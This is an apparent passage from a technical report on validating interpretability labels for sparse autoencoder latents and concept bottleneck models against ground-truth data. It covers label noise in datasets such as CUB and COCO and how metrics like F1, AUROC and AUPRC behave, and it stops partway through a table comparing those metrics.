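# Checking the labels of learned concepts against ground truth before using them

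## Learned concepts, their labels and the uses that depend on them

Neural networks learn internal variables that nobody designed. Researchers try to understand a network by finding out what each variable responds to and naming it, for example "baseball", "Golden Gate Bridge" or "striped belly". The name is a label for a concept, which is a property that people can name and that an example has or lacks, or has to some degree. To check a label, researchers compare the variable with ground truth, a record of which examples have the concept that was made without using the variable.

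A researcher might run thousands of bird photographs through an image model, pick one learned variable (a latent) and sort the photographs by its activation, the number it takes for each one. If the top few all show birds with stripes across the belly, the researcher names the latent "striped belly". Much published labelling starts this way. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues introduced latents from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with examples from the twenty texts that activated each one most strongly. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues automated the naming by giving GPT-4.1 ten strongly activating images and ten non-activating ones and asking for a short description. They add that a concept name obtained this way "is only a hypothesis".

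The top few photographs show only a small part of the latent's behaviour. A latent fires when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero, and most firings are weaker than those shown. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) by default illustrates each latent with the texts that activate it most strongly. One latent in the paper, from a model that sorts news articles by topic, fires on sports statistics. If its weaker firings covered sports news of any kind, a name based only on the top texts would be too narrow. Similarly, the bird latent might fire most strongly on striped bellies and more weakly on any streaky plumage.

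The top photographs also leave out the striped birds on which the latent does not fire. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires only on the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both fit those three pictures, and only the other three, on which the unit does not fire, rule out "animal". Similarly, if the bird latent fires on striped sparrows but on no other striped bird, its top photographs will not show this.

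The photographs also do not show whether the image model uses the latent to identify the species. The model's output may depend entirely on other variables.

### Where latents come from

Most of the latents discussed here come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a larger model's activations, the numbers that one layer of the larger model computes for an input. An SAE converts these activations into a much longer list of latents, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept. They label latents rather than the layer's own neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions.

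It does this in two steps. Write $x$ for the activations, $z$ for the list of latents and $\hat{x}$ for the SAE's reconstruction of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. For each latent, it takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. One common choice of $\sigma$ sets every negative value to zero; another keeps only the $K$ largest values. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds up the results. The encoder therefore determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what the latent then contributes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the two halves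 as detective and generative. The difference matters for labels because a label based on a latent's top examples describes the encoder, while changing the latent's value to alter the model's behaviour relies on the decoder.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, $S(z)$, grows with the number or size of the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. (If $\sigma$ keeps a fixed number of values, it can enforce sparsity without the penalty.) In practice, very few latents are active. For each token (roughly a word or part of one), Kerrigan and colleagues turned 768 activations into 6,144 latents and let eight be active. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

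This objective uses no concept labels, so it does not explicitly reward an SAE for aligning its latents with concepts that people define, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *AlignSAE*. They tested this on GPT-2, a small, older language model, with six biographical relations such as birth city. For each relation, they measured the gap between how much the most informative latent reveals about it and how much the second most informative latent reveals. For a standard SAE the gap was zero on all six, so no relation had a single latent that was more informative about it than all the others. This does not show that the information was missing, since two equally informative latents also give a gap of zero.

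Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that training the same SAE twice on the same data can yield different concepts and different firings. They also prove that the firings can differ even when the decoder directions are the same. For at least one set of directions, whenever an encoder reconstructs well, another reconstructs equally well but fires different latents on some inputs. The theorem concerns a dictionary built for the purpose, and they give conditions under which the firings are nearly determined. Even under those conditions, a latent that comes out the same in every training run may not match any concept a person would name.

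*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that an SAE's design always biases it implicitly towards concepts organised in a particular way inside the model, so a concept organised otherwise may never get a clean latent. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence from edited texts that how much an edit changes the meaning, as people judge it, does not correspond to how much it changes which latents are active.

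### Models that predict the concepts first

One way to avoid the naming problem is to choose the concepts in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a first stage $g$ to predict a list of named concepts from the input and a second stage $f$ to predict the answer from that list alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. For knee X-rays, the list held ten clinical variables, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer was the severity of arthritis. For birds, it held 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the answer was one of 200 species. Because the second stage uses only the list, a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can overwrite that entry and see whether the predicted severity changes.

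Here the training does use concept labels, which is an advantage over an SAE, but the question about the striped belly still applies. Koh and colleagues say that such an edit is valid only to the extent that the predicted concepts align with the true ones. They estimated the alignment on labelled examples kept back from training and got an error of about 3 per cent on the bird attributes. But they also warned that a skewed test set lets a model score well by learning spurious correlations, and their bird labels made this easy. To remove noise, they assigned attributes by majority within a species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled black-winged. A model can then predict wing colour very well by recognising the crow from other features.

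*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 38,400 generated images, each showing a familiar species with one attribute it does not normally have. When shown a blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck model still predicted a blue crown. The bottleneck models tested could not reliably detect the substituted attributes, and Bader and colleagues conclude that such models infer the concepts from the species they predict. Some of the failing models had learned from labels made image by image, so the majority rule cannot fully explain the failures. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) had already reported that the predicted concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

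Another problem is leakage. The number in the "bone spur" slot can carry information about the answer that has nothing to do with bone spurs, and the second stage will learn to use it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how the model then looks accurate but behaves erratically when somebody edits a concept. De Santis and colleagues cite an earlier result by Yan and colleagues, who replaced the concepts with random words and found that accuracy stayed about the same.

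De Santis and colleagues combine the two approaches. They take their concepts from an SAE but don't use its latents directly as the bottleneck, because the latents' names are so hard to validate. Instead, they have GPT-4.1 mark each concept as present or absent on up to 1,000 images and train new predictors on those marks. This seems sensible to me only if the marks are right, and the new predictors still need the same check.

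### Splitting and absorption

Splitting is a common failure of SAEs in which one concept is spread over several latents, each covering part of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "math" latent in a small SAE that splits into separate latents for "algebra", "geometry" and so on in a larger one. They also found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting does little harm once someone has noticed it, because the concept is present whenever either latent fires.

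*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that "striped belly" may split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. These are components of the concept, whereas the two L latents are cases of theirs. A bird with striped wings and a plain belly could activate both the stripes latent and the belly latent, and "striped belly" would be an inaccurate label for either one alone.

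In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers instead. For example, an SAE can represent the word "short" with two active latents, "starts with S" and "short", or it can add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder of the "short" latent and fire only that one. The second option reconstructs the input just as well with a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four known features, where it appeared as soon as one feature occurred only alongside another. They then found it in every one of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they examined.

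Absorption is the worse of the two problems for labelling. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2, a "starts with S" latent fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". Nobody would find this gap by reading the latent's top examples, so the label can give what Chanin and colleagues call a "false sense of understanding".

### What a wrong label costs

The damage a wrong label does depends on how the label is used. One use is transfer, which means applying the latent and its label to data or in a model where nobody has tested them. A wrong label then stops holding, usually without warning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT whose most activating sentences suggested song titles in one dataset and a different reading in each of two others. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have thought its reading well supported.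 Because labels can fit unseen texts poorly, the data-analysis toolkit in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a procedure for relabelling a latent from ten documents on which it fires and ten on which it does not.

A second use is intervention, which means changing a latent's activation, or a predicted concept value, and observing what the model then does. If the label is wrong, the person changes something other than what they intended. Klotz and colleagues show a latent matched to "sports ball" whose top four images are all about tennis, one of them with no visible ball. Raising that latent to add a ball could also add the court and the racket. Silencing the "starts with S" latent would change too little, because the model holds that information elsewhere for "short". Better labels seem to help with steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a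 concept. Jørgensen and Hansen obtained much stronger steering after they used tags that forum users had attached to their own posts, such as "baseball", to help select and label latents.

The third use is display, where a person reads the label and draws a conclusion, so an error misleads that person. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that shows latents alongside a classifier's predictions and tried it on five doctoral students in related fields. Some of the students had trouble reproducing a latent's firings with test texts of their own, partly because words outside the displayed snippet can influence the activation. These students were specialists with examples in front of them, and a user who sees only the label has much less to go on. People can also read too much into a good label. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception and cautioned that knowing about lies,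 being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, which a screen that reads "deception: active" does not distinguish.

### Three claims inside one label

To say that a latent "is" the striped-belly latent is to make at least three claims, and each can hold without the others.

The weakest claim about a labeled latent is that it tracks the concept, meaning it is active when the concept is present and inactive when the concept is absent. Templeton and colleagues test for "specificity", which means that the concept is reliably present when the latent is active. This test covers only cases where the latent is active, so a latent labeled "striped birds" could pass while missing most striped birds. Testing whether a latent tracks a concept therefore also requires checking cases where the latent is inactive. Some measures of agreement combine both kinds of case.

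The next claim is that the latent tracks this concept and not a correlate, something that tends to occur with it. Even high agreement on ordinary data cannot establish this, because the two occur together there, as blue crowns do with blue jays. Klotz and colleagues found a milder case with the attribute "orange upperparts". Three of the four top birds had orange plumage on their undersides, so the matched latents had apparently detected the colour but not its location. Distinguishing a concept from its correlate requires examples in which only one of them is present, and these are often so rare that someone has to make them.

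The last claim is that the model's output depends on the latent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, includes this in its standard for calling a neuron "blue". The neuron's activation must be high on the word and near zero elsewhere, and manipulating it must shift the model towards or away from blue things. The output can also depend on a latent in ways its label doesn't suggest. Chanin and colleagues studied a latent that, by any reading of its top examples, is about the word "short". Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to give the word's first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did, and the effect disappeared after they removed the S direction from the latent.

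Dependence in this sense describes only the model. Koh and colleagues imagine that swelling accompanies severe arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model could rightly use swelling to predict the grade, and correcting its "swelling" value could improve the prediction. Reducing the patient's actual swelling, however, would not improve the arthritis.

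## Where ground truth comes from and how it can be wrong

To test whether a latent tracks striped bellies, a researcher needs to know which birds have them. This information usually comes from a dataset that somebody labelled for another purpose, and any mistake in the labels raises or lowers the latent's measured accuracy.

### Images labelled by people

Koh and colleagues trained their bird models on CUB, the usual dataset for birds, which holds 11,788 photographs. For each one, a single worker on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk marked 312 attributes as present or absent and recorded how certain each judgement was. These labels are detailed enough to test one property of one part of the bird, but they are noisy. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, although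 the worker marked attributes of its body and tail as present.

Some labels that look wrong are correct. The three birds with orange undersides that activated the "orange upperparts" latents of Klotz and colleagues are correctly labelled as not having orange upperparts. Relabelling them would not help, but renaming the latents "orange plumage" might. For "striped breast", however, Klotz and colleagues found a striped bird that an annotator had clearly mislabelled.

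The majority vote that Koh and colleagues used to remove such noise introduces its own errors. Saralajew and colleagues compared the resulting species labels with the workers' original marks and found agreement on only about 82 per cent of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose to just 84 per cent when they kept only the marks workers were most certain about, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the gap. A bird's pose can hide some attributes, and others vary within a species, for instance between males and females.

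Koh and colleagues reported an error of about 3 per cent on the bird attributes, measured against these species labels. A model that went by what is visible in each photograph would disagree with the labels far more often. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can reach such a low error only by predicting what is typical of the species. Label errors can therefore make the wrong variable score better. For example, a latent that fires on every crow would match the species label "black wings" better than a latent that fires only when black wings are in view.

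Even labels for whole objects can be wrong. In COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every image, so a missing label should mean that the object is absent. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the labels for 500 COCO images used in POPE, a test of whether models can tell if a given object is in a picture. Two people relabelled the images by consensus. Of the "present" labels, 9.3 per cent were wrong and another 13.8 per cent were unclear. The wrong ones included a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli, and the unclear cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the "absent" labels, only 1.7 per cent were wrong and 4.3 per cent unclear. Where "absent" labels were wrong, the original annotators had typically missed something hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw.

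Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, reannotated COCO's 5,000 validation images, ended up with 40 per cent more objects, and concluded that missing labels are the main kind of error. This seems to contradict Neuhaus and Hein, who asked only whether an image contains an object of a given kind. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues instead counted individual objects, many of them small or in crowds. Overlooking the tenth person in a crowd does not make the label "person" wrong for the image, but it does matter if a researcher scores a latent on each small patch separately.

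### Tags, and the direction of an error

Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from eleven forums of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. These tags cover thousands of topics at no cost to the researcher, but users choose them to describe what a post is mainly about, so they leave out other things it mentions. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of a post that is tagged "PhD" and "Applications" and briefly mentions Europe. A Europe latent that fires on this post is right, but it looks like a false positive because the tag is missing. The opposite mistake would be to tag a post about baseball "Formula 1". A Formula 1 latent would be right not to fire, but the tag would make this look like a miss.

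The effect on the scores is easy to work out for a perfect latent, one that fires on exactly the posts that have the concept. Let $m$ be the share of those posts that lack the tag, and $w$ the share of tagged posts that do not have the concept. Then

$$\text{measured precision} = 1 - m, \qquad \text{measured recall} = 1 - w.$$

If users leave out the tag on 40 per cent of the posts that mention Europe and never add it by mistake, a perfect Europe latent scores 60 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall. In the COCO images that Neuhaus and Hein checked, the wrong "present" labels alone would limit a perfect latent's recall to about 91 per cent on average. A latent that shared the annotators' mistakes, for example by firing on scooters as well as motorcycles, would score better than the perfect one.

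Jørgensen and Hansen expect missing tags to be much more common than mistaken ones. This is plausible, especially since they appended other users' comments to each post, and comments can raise topics that the post's author never meant to tag. But this is a hypothesis, and they did not count the errors. To make passing mentions count for less, they used a calibrated version of F1 that favours latents that fire on a larger share of a post's tokens.

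### Games

In a board game, a program can work out the exact position from the list of moves, so the labels contain no human error. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. For chess they defined 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each type of piece on each square. For each property they took the highest F1 of any latent, then averaged these scores. The best SAEs reached 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello. Linear probes, classifiers trained with the labels on the model's full activations, reached 0.98 and 0.99.

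Because the labels are this reliable, annotation errors cannot explain the low SAE scores, and the probes show that the information is present in the model. Some of the shortfall comes from requiring a single latent to cover each property. When Karvonen and colleagues instead reconstructed the whole board from every latent that indicated some property with at least 95 per cent precision, the best F1 rose to 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello.

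Exact labels can still describe the position in the wrong terms. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents typically track properties relative to the player whose turn it is, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". A good latent of this kind would look unreliable if they tested it against "white king" labels on both players' turns, so they used only positions in which White was about to move. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) avoids the problem in Othello by labelling each square "mine", "theirs" or blank.

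It is less clear how well games can rank different SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant differences between designs on these tests, but *From States to Dynamics* compared eight designs with similar numbers of active latents and found that their F1 for reconstructing the Othello board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Ordinary language also has no agreed list of properties comparable to the squares of a board, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that even their own list depends on what researchers thought to include.

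### Features planted in synthetic data

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from features they defined themselves, without using a language model, so they know every feature and every time it fires.

They first give each of 16,384 features a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and an optimisation step then pushes them apart, but with so many features some overlap is unavoidable. For each sample, a random process decides which features fire. The commonest are set to fire on up to 40 per cent of samples and the rarest on 0.05 per cent, and some tend to fire together. Most of the features also belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does (as "golden retriever" implies "dog") and features with the same parent never fire together. The activation is then the sum

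$$a = \sum_i c_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength on this sample (zero if it does not fire) and $b$ is a constant. On average, 34 features fire per sample.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million such samples. They paired each latent with the planted feature whose direction it most resembled and measured how well its firings matched that feature's. The best of the five designs reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974. The comparison is inexact because the probes covered only the 4,096 most frequent features, while the latents could be paired with any feature. Still, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built the data with correct labels and made each concept a simple direction, so neither label errors nor more complex concepts can explain why the SAEs fall short.

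Increasing the average number of latents active at once from 15 to 45 raised recall and lowered precision: the latents caught more of the true firings but also fired more often when the feature was absent. A latent can therefore look too narrow or too broad for its name partly because of a training setting. A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that the latents match real features.

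Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. They argue that an SAE that fails when every feature is a direction has little hope on a real model. This is reasonable regarding the form of the features, but the test's difficulty also depends on choices that nobody can check against a real model, such as the number of features and how strongly they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlap in their benchmark is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If features overlap less in real models, an SAE could do better on those models than on the benchmark.

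A good score on the benchmark would show even less. Some concepts in real models may not be single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns", phenomena that nobody has thought to include. The planted features also have no meaning, so the benchmark can test whether a latent matches a feature but not whether a person would name the latent correctly.

### Supervised dictionaries as a stand-in

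Nobody knows the true features of a language model trained on ordinary text, but researchers can build a substitute for a narrow task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* for sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For example, if a sentence names Mary and John and then stops after "John gave a book to", GPT-2 should complete it with "Mary". The researchers described each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two names comes first. They knew all three exactly because they wrote the sentences from templates.

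They then computed a vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{next}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{next}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

Adding a sentence's three vectors to the overall average approximates the sentence's activation. The full set of vectors is called a supervised feature dictionary because it plays the same role as an SAE's decoder but comes from labelled data.

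A dictionary like this needs checking before it can serve as a standard for SAEs. Makelov and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the approximations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name survived. They also removed the approximated part, keeping only what the approximations had missed, and measured how much of the preference was lost. They concluded that the approximations were both sufficient and necessary for the task. They also used the vectors to steer the model. These checks show that the attributes capture what is needed for the task, though a different set of vectors might do so equally well.

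The three attributes came from an earlier, detailed study of how GPT-2 completes these sentences, and few tasks have been studied so closely. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automates part of this work. It takes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimates how much the output would change if a signal between two components of the model took its value from the other prompt. The signals with the largest effects show where the model represents the attribute, and *SAGE* computes the dictionary there. The paper applies this method to GPT-2 and two other models, including Gemma 2 2B. The researcher still has to list the attributes and their possible values.

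The main objection to supervised dictionaries is that they test only concepts the researcher already thought of. A latent that responds to sentences set in a shop will match none of the three attributes and will score badly, even if it tracks shops perfectly. *Position* (2025) extends the objection to large evaluations of SAEs, including one with 113 text-classification tasks. It argues that these test how well SAEs handle known concepts, whereas the strength of SAEs is in discovering unknown ones. Makelov and colleagues share part of this concern, cautioning that concepts that make sense to people may not match the model's computations. They also found the choice of attributes to be crucial.

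*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) withholds known concepts, such as "person", from an SAE's training and then checks whether the latents recover them. Success suggests that the same procedure could find concepts nobody has labelled, although the test relies on concepts that people had already named. A latent that matches none of the named concepts is best described as unmatched, since it may track a concept that hasn't been named.

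### Labels written by language models

Language models can label far more examples than people can, and the same model can both name a latent and judge whether the name fits. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires, mostly those with the highest activations, and describes the latent. A language model then reads the description and 14 unmarked texts and predicts which texts activate the latent. Ten of the texts are random, two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, and two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations.

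The score measures whether the description helps a language model predict the latent, without using any independent record of the concept. If the model misunderstands a technical term in the same way when it writes the description and when it judges it, the error will not show up in the score. Random texts are also easy to reject. If a latent fires only on sports statistics and its description is just "sports", few of the ten random texts will be about sports, so the judge will rarely make the mistake that would show the description is too broad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adds that choices in how the description is generated can influence the score, so a low score may reflect a badly written description of a clear latent.

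The test is circular if it checks the label against the same texts used to write it. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, a language model writes each label from a latent's top examples, and the final check is whether the label matches the latent's strongest activations. This can catch a careless summary, but it cannot show that the label is right, because any accurate summary of the top examples will pass, even if it fits none of the other texts that activate the latent. Using new top examples would help only a little, since they also leave out weaker activations and cases where the latent should have activated but did not.

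*SAGE* (2025), a labelling system unrelated to the work of Venhoff and colleagues, tests each label on examples that were not used to write it, drawn from high, medium and low activations. It also has a language model write new sentences from the label alone and counts how many activate the latent to at least half the highest level in the latent's original top ten examples. This removes the circularity of testing a label on the examples it came from, but a language model still decides what the label means.

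### Checking the record itself

Ground truth is most trustworthy when the people who create it do not know what the latent does. Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators who saw a suggested class for an object were more likely to choose it. The effect was clear for kitchen objects in COCO and weak or absent in a dataset of street scenes. Someone who sees a photograph next to the name "striped belly" may similarly be too quick to see stripes.

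It also helps to have several people label each object. Penquitt and colleagues collected at least eleven judgements per object and recorded how they were divided. If six people say a teddy bear is a bear and five say it is not, a latent that matches the minority answer is only slightly wrong. CUB lacks this information because only one worker labelled each photograph.

Relabelling everything takes a lot of work, so researchers often recheck only the cases where the labels and the predictions disagree. After a single look at the picture, *SpecLook* (2026), a method for making image-reading models faster, gave 234 answers that were wrong according to the original POPE labels. Under the corrected labels of Neuhaus and Hein, 137 of these were right, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were clear errors.

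The same approach can correct a latent's precision. Suppose the Europe latent fires on 1,000 posts and 600 of them have the tag, so its apparent precision is 60 per cent. A researcher rereads 100 of the 400 untagged posts and finds that 70 mention Europe. So about 280 of those 400 firings were correct, which raises the estimated precision to 88 per cent.

However, rechecking only the disagreements can never lower a score, because every correction turns a disagreement into an agreement. Neuhaus and Hein avoided this bias by relabelling all the images. A less laborious safeguard is to reread a random sample of the agreements as well. Some of the 600 tagged posts may not mention Europe, which would lower the precision. Other posts may mention Europe but neither carry the tag nor activate the latent, which would lower the recall.

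## Counting agreement between one latent and one concept

Suppose a researcher has labels for 10,000 bird photographs, and 100 of them show a striped belly. The latent named "striped belly" fires on 150 photographs, of which 80 show stripes. A confusion matrix is a table of counts that sets what the latent indicates against what the ground truth says:

| | Striped belly | No striped belly | Total |
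|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 80 true positives (TP) | 70 false positives (FP) | 150 |
| Latent is silent | 20 misses, or false negatives (FN) | 9,830 true negatives (TN) | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all examples that have the concept, is 1 per cent. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of striped birds on which the latent fires:

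$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{80}{150} = 0.53, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80.$$

Two common measures combine these. F1 is their harmonic mean. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the correct firings by the number of photographs on which the latent fires, the bird has stripes, or both:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{160}{250} = 0.64, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{80}{170} = 0.47.$$

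F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the two always rank latents in the same order. Neither uses the 9,830 true negatives. Accuracy does, and here they make up nearly all of it:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} = \frac{9{,}910}{10{,}000} = 0.991.$$

A latent that never fired would have an accuracy of 0.990. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of striped birds and the share of other birds that the latent gets right:

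$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right) = 0.896.$$

Correlation can also be computed from the four counts. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when firing is unrelated to the concept:

$$r = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = 0.65.$$

So the same latent scores anywhere from 0.47 to 0.99, depending on the measure.

### The same latent at another base rate

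Now suppose that half of the 10,000 photographs show a striped belly, and that the latent still fires on 80 per cent of striped birds (the hit rate, $h$) and on 70 of every 9,900 others (the false-alarm rate, $f$, about 0.7 per cent). It now has 4,000 hits, 1,000 misses and about 35 false positives. Precision rises from 0.53 to 0.99 and F1 from 0.64 to 0.89, while accuracy falls from 0.991 to 0.896. Recall and balanced accuracy stay the same.

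Writing F1 in terms of the two rates and the base rate $\pi$ shows why:

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{1+h+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,f}.$$

At a base rate of one half, the factor in front of $f$ is 1. At 1 per cent it is 99, because for every striped bird there are 99 without stripes, each of which could cause a false alarm. An F1 score from a half-positive test set is therefore a poor guide to how often the latent will be right on ordinary photographs.

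### Measures that use the strength of a firing

All the scores above treat a weak firing and a strong one alike. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares activations. It is the probability that a random example with the concept activates the latent more than a random example without it, with ties counting half. If $P$ is the set of examples with the concept, $Q$ the set without it, and $a_i$ the activation on example $i$, then

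$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|Q|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in Q}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i>a_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=a_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a latent that is only ever on or off, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) comes from lowering the threshold step by step, from the highest activation to the lowest, and computing precision and recall at each step $k$:

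$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (\text{recall}_k-\text{recall}_{k-1})\,\text{precision}_k.$$

AUROC and AUPRC can behave very differently for a rare concept. In the bird example, the 70 false firings might all be weaker than the 80 correct ones, or all stronger. If the activation is exactly zero whenever the latent doesn't fire, AUPRC is 0.80 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, while AUROC only drops from 0.899 to 0.894. AUROC changes little because almost all of its comparisons involve the 9,830 photographs on which the latent correctly doesn't fire.

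Many researchers conclude from such examples that AUPRC is the better measure for rare concepts. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong as a general rule. They rewrite both areas as averages over thresholds $t$ drawn from the activations of the examples that have the concept:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{q(t)}\right].$$

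Here $f(t)$ is the false-alarm rate at threshold $t$, and $q(t)$ is the share of all examples with activations above $t$. Dividing by $q(t)$ gives more weight to false alarms at high thresholds, where few examples remain. McDermott and colleagues then consider swapping two neighbouring examples that are ranked in the wrong order. Correcting this mistake improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but it improves AUPRC more if the pair is near the top.

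By this argument, the choice of metric depends on how people will use the latent. AUPRC suits someone who will look only at the strongest firings and wants to avoid false alarms. It is a poor guide when misses matter more, because fixing a miss means ranking an example with a low activation higher. It can also favour groups in which the concept is common. If striped bellies are frequent among sparrows and rare among finches, choosing the latent with the highest AUPRC may mostly favour latents that rank sparrows well.

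### Testing the measures with wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by giving them deliberately wrong labels. They kept each unit's activations the same and changed which examples were labelled as having the concept. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding more at random, which imitates a name that is too broad. If the original concept was right, the score should fall in both tests. A measure passed a test if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units.

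They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, covering image models, language models and concept bottleneck models, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly. They treat the unit's firing as the truth and the concept as the prediction, so their "recall" is what this report calls precision, and their "precision" is what it calls recall. Their inverse AUC, inverse AUPRC and inverse balanced accuracy are the AUROC, AUPRC and balanced accuracy given above. The table uses this report's names, and its last column comes from a separate ranking test.

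| Measure | Units whose score fell, half the labels removed (%) | Units whose score fell, labels doubled (%) | Ranking test (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 99.5 | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.87 |
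| AUROC | 52.8 | 100.0 | 0.76 |
| AUPRC | 99.2 | 95.6 | 0.69 |

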